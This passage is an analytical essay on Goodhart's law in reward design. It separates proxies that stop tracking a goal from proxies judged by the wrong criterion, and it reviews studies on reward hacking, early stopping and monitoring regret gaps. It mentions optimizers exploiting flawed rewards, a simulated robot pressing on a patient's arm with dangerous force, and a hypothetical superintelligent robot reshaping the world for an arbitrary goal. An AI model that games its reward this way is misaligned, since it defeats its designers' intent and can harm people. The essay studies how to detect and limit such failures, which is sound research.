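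Broad categories can easily cover every case, but they may not help in choosing a remedy. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify Goodhart effects as strong, weak or benign, according to how much damage optimization does. The ministry could use this classification to judge how worried to be, but not to decide whether to replace the test or put less pressure on it.

### Five faults under four classifications

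Suppose the ministry's proxy has one of these faults:

- It agrees with the goal and then diverges, like a score that keeps rising with practice after learning has peaked at 6 hours.
- It is the goal with its sign reversed, like the score in classes where learning is $10 - x$.
- It is unrelated to the goal, like the number of letters in a school's name.
- It matches a wrong criterion in every state, like the short test in the example with five schools.
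- It only shares a cause with the goal. Good teaching raises both scores and learning, but altering a score does nothing for learning.

We could merge construct error with the other categories and call them all range errors, as the range thesis suggests. We could add it to Goodhart's law as a fifth category. We could exclude it from the law because no relationship collapsed, as Laidlaw and colleagues exclude a reversed reward from reward hacking. Or we could describe every failure on two scales, a range scale for how far the agreement between proxy and goal extends and a criterion scale for how well the standard used in the check tracks the goal.

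| Fault | Merge | Add a category | Exclude | Two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then diverges | Range error | Extremal | Goodhart | Agrees near the start; sound criterion |
| Sign reversed | Range error | Construct | Not Goodhart | No agreement at the start; sound criterion |
| Unrelated | Range error | Construct | Not Goodhart | No agreement at the start; sound criterion |
| Matches a wrong criterion | Range error | Construct | Not Goodhart | No agreement at the start; wrong criterion |
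| Shares a cause | Range error | Causal | Goodhart | Agrees until someone alters the proxy; sound criterion |

The table assumes that a sound criterion is available unless the fault is a wrong one.

Merging the categories covers every case but doesn't distinguish between them. Excluding construct error keeps the meaning of Goodhart's law clear but leaves three of the five faults without a name. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to define reward hacking, not list everything that can go wrong with a reward, so this gap is no objection to their work. However, the ministry would need another classification as well.

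A fifth category would give those three faults a name, but it would group a reversed score with a test that matches the wrong examination, and these need different remedies. The two scales separate them and can also describe a proxy with both faults, as SWE-bench Verified had, whereas a list of categories encourages people to pick one. But using the scales requires someone to judge the criterion, which may be harder than judging the proxy.

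### What would help with each fault

| Fault | Would checking more states expose it? | Does staying near the start help? | Is a new measure needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then diverges | Yes, if the later states already exist | Yes, it keeps the early gain | Only for use far from the start |
| Sign reversed | An ordinary sample is enough | It only limits the loss | Yes, but reversing the old one works |
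| Unrelated | An ordinary sample is enough | It only limits side effects | Yes |
| Matches a wrong criterion | No | Only if the proxy also tracks the goal to some extent | Usually, after finding a better criterion |
| Shares a cause | Only if the new states include altered scores | Yes for selecting, no for altering the proxy | Only if people will act on the proxy |

A reversed proxy is the easiest of these to repair because it contains as much information about the goal as a perfect one, whereas an unrelated proxy contains none. If the ministry chose schools by the length of their names, average learning would stay about the same. But a powerful enough optimizer can do harm by pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues compare a humanoid robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a reward produced by an untrained neural network. The first falls over,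 while the second might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Limiting the second robot's abilities would prevent the damage but wouldn't make the robot useful.

When the proxy only shares a cause with the goal, the remedy depends on how people use the proxy. A ministry can keep using the test to find good schools, but if it wants to pay for improvement, it needs a measure closer to the teaching.

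### Why less optimization can't rescue a bad proxy

The main practical argument for keeping construct error separate is that limiting optimization can preserve an initial gain but can't create one. Stopping in time keeps the improvement if the starting covariance is positive, but if it is negative, it is best not to optimize at all. In the eleven classes that practice for 0 to 10 hours, a pressure of $b = 0.2$ raised average learning slightly. If learning is $10 - x$ instead, any pressure lowers the average, and more pressure lowers it further. At $b = 0.2$, it falls from 5 to about 3.15.

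Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training on a flawed reward. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy is then a point, and each reward function has a direction in which its total rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, an optimizer that starts in the interior and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

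The possible policies fill only a many-sided solid. When the optimizer reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, so its path bends away from the proxy's direction. The path may bend so far that the true reward begins to fall.

Suppose the designer knows that the two rewards' directions differ by at most $\theta$. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most $\varphi + \theta$, and the true reward can't fall as long as this is no more than 90 degrees. The designer can find $\varphi$ without seeing the true reward, because the proxy rises at a rate proportional to $\cos\varphi$ for each unit of distance. It is therefore safe to continue as long as

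$$\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta.$$

The designer should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below half its maximum if $\theta$ is 30 degrees, or below 87 percent of its maximum if $\theta$ is 60 degrees. If $\theta$ could be more than 90 degrees, even the first step might lower the true reward, so no stopping point can guarantee a gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in different proportions. The true reward finished below its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments with ordinary training, and in none with the rule. But the rule has to allow for the worst possible true reward, so it often stops training too soon. The average loss of true reward was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the environment. The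 median loss was only about 0.1 percent in the randomly generated problems, but some runs in every kind of environment lost nearly all of the true reward.

The method also depends on the designer's value for the angle $\theta$. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from an expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A wrong criterion would make this estimate unreliable. In the example with five schools, a ministry that trusted the long examination would estimate an angle of zero and see no reason to stop. But the test is uncorrelated with the goal, so the real angle is 90 degrees.

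Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, use a simpler method. They track a separate evaluation score and stop training when it falls. They simulated a computing platform that mostly trains language models on learned rewards. In 60 percent of those reward-training runs, the evaluation score peaks between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then falls, while in the rest it keeps improving. Their system stops a run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best saved version of the model. It caught 99.3 percent of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped a run when its training loss leveled off caught only 38.3 percent of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 24.7 percent of the healthy ones.

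These results come from simulated curves, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the evaluation score measures real quality. Their simulation doesn't include a reward that was wrong from the start. With such a reward, the score would begin to fall almost immediately. Stopping then would save computing time, but the best saved version would be little better than the model before training. If the evaluation had the same fault as the reward, the score would not trigger a stop.

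Some ways of monitoring training can miss a construct error altogether. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, defines a "regret gap" that should grow when a model gains proxy reward at the expense of true reward. If $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes in average proxy and true reward since training began, the gap is

$$\Delta p - \alpha\,\Delta v, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)},$$

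where $\alpha$ comes from the first tenth of training, a period in which the method assumes that the two rewards move together. If the proxy is actually the true reward with its sign reversed, then $\alpha = -1$ and $\Delta p = -\Delta v$, so the gap stays at zero however bad the model becomes. The paper also proposes tracking the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window, which would expose the problem immediately. A correlation that begins near 1 and then declines suggests a range error, and one that is low or negative from the beginning suggests a construct error. But either method requires the true reward, or a good substitute for it, throughout training.

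Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even if a designer can convey only a tiny amount of information about the goal, some proxy within that limit will do better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that optimization is suitably limited. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but not that every proxy has a useful level of optimization.

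### Thirty experts write a reward

A separate question is whether designers can tell the two faults apart in practice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a simple simulation. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible.

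Each participant wrote a reward by giving a number to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 one.

One of the two faults the researchers looked for was an invalid task specification, meaning a reward whose best policy doesn't perform the task as well as the best policy for the true goal. To check for this, they calculated approximately optimal policies directly, without using the participant's learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. For example, one participant gave the agent 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy for that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

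A reward is overfitted if it works well only with particular algorithms or settings. The researchers tried all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted the submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier reward did much better with at least one of the algorithms. This happened to 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the standard algorithms, but submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

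In this study the two faults are easy to distinguish. If the reward is invalid, a better algorithm will only optimize for the wrong behavior more effectively. If the reward is valid but overfitted, another algorithm may fix the problem. Overfitting is similar to a range error, except that the range consists of algorithms and settings.

But the distinction between invalid and overfitted rewards doesn't match the one between construct errors and range errors. Of the 16 rewards that were invalid in at least one layout, 11 were valid in the easiest one. The simulation chose layouts at random, so the difficult ones were part of the starting distribution, but a participant whose few trials happened to use easy layouts could still have seen one of these 11 rewards succeed every time. That participant would have called its later failure a range error, while someone who had tried every layout would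 have said that the reward never specified the task.

Booth and colleagues could separate the faults only because they knew the true goal and could calculate the best policy for any reward. They acknowledge that their method wouldn't readily apply where the true goal is hard to specify. A designer in that position who sees an agent behave badly may not know whether the reward is wrong or the algorithm hasn't learned yet.

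*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes an easier test, which is to score behavior that no optimizer produced. The paper's simulated robots learned from rewards written by language models. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Training might have caused the strange movements, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

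This shows that the benchmark's reward scores some behavior incorrectly even when nobody has trained a policy on it. It doesn't show a construct error, because the reward might still rank ordinary gaits correctly. To find out, someone would have to score a range of them, both good and bad.

The raters were a limited criterion too, since there were only two and both had helped write the paper. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve assisting a patient. Video doesn't show some of what matters in those tasks, such as force. In one, a robot scratching a patient's arm at one point pressed on it with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. We therefore can't tell from the low correlation whether the ratings or the benchmark were at fault.

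### When all the designer has is a passed check

The case for merging range errors and wrong criteria into one category is that they can look exactly the same before anyone relies on the proxy. In both cases, the designer has a sample, a standard and a good result. A designer who knew which fault was present could fix it, so the distinction may seem to become available too late to serve as a warning.

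In a post for the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz comes close to this view. Mateusz classifies Goodhart failures by which part of someone's causal understanding was wrong and why. The person may have learned something false, something true that no longer held when they acted, or something true that their own action disrupted. Mateusz writes that the difference between learning something false and learning something that fails to carry over isn't important for the post's purpose, because what matters is having a causal picture that works when we act. But Mateusz still lists the reasons separately in a table and suggests that they might help in finding remedies.

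Several recommendations apply to both faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) advises validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, since a positive correlation in a reference distribution is limited evidence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends a fixed limit on optimization, which would also apply whichever fault is present.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a similar caution into the agent. Designers usually write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind and check that it works there. The agent therefore treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those scenarios. If it reaches an unfamiliar kind of terrain, it considers several goals that would explain the reward and avoids plans that score badly under some of them.

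Booth and colleagues see their results as supporting this approach, which is a sensible response to the rewards that worked only in easy layouts. It offers less protection against a construct error, because the agent assumes that the reward produced the right behavior in the training scenarios. If the designer misjudged that behavior, the agent will infer the wrong goal and may register no uncertainty about it on familiar terrain.

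Validation under realistic pressure has the same limitation. If a ministry tried its bonus in a few districts but judged the results by the long examination, it would still miss that examination's errors. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) similarly warns that its own method, which measures how well a reward matches a person's stated preferences, can mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

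Designers can also use the distinction before they find any fault. Suppose the ministry has money for one more study and could either visit schools unlike those in its sample or judge the same schools by a different standard. If it has checked many kinds of school against a single examination, a second standard is probably the better choice. If it has used several good standards but only in one wealthy district, it should visit other districts. Someone who thinks of both faults as range errors might keep adding schools in either case.

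Both faults warrant the same initial caution but different precautions. Merging them works as a reminder that a passed check may be misleading, but it is less useful for deciding what to check next. It could also lead a developer to believe that limiting optimization protects against a reward that was wrong from the start.

### What counts as Goodhart's law

Whether construct error belongs under Goodhart's law depends on how we define the law, and people already disagree about whether one of the four existing kinds of Goodhart failure belongs there. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure doesn't, because if higher proxy values still go with higher average values of the goal, the proxy hasn't stopped being a good measure. The proxy was already imperfect, and selecting on it didn't make it worse.

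The post suggests two ways to resolve this. We could drop regressional failure and keep the other three kinds, or we could define the law more broadly, as the claim that attempts to optimize a goal through an imperfect but correlated proxy will often fail. The author prefers a narrower version, which counts only failures beyond the obvious error that comes from an imperfect correlation.

These definitions differ on whether selecting by a very weak test is a Goodhart failure. Suppose scores depend so much on pupils' homes that a school scoring 20 points above the mean is on average only 0.4 points above the mean in learning, and that this ratio is the same at every score. Selecting schools by this test will usually disappoint the ministry, so the wide definition counts it as a Goodhart failure. The popular definition doesn't, because the test was never a good measure. The author's preferred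 version doesn't either, because the weak correlation is enough to explain the disappointment.

None of these definitions covers a proxy that is unrelated to the goal. To include one, we would have to remove the word "correlated" from the wide definition. Goodhart's law would then mean only that people who optimize for something other than their goal often fail to achieve it. Construct error would fit as a fifth category, but the law would no longer describe anything specific to measures that once worked.

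It therefore seems better to leave construct error out of Goodhart's law but record it separately, using the scales for range and criterion. If the ministry's test is as weak as the one above, reducing the bonus won't make the scores a good measure of learning, whichever definition of the law the ministry prefers.
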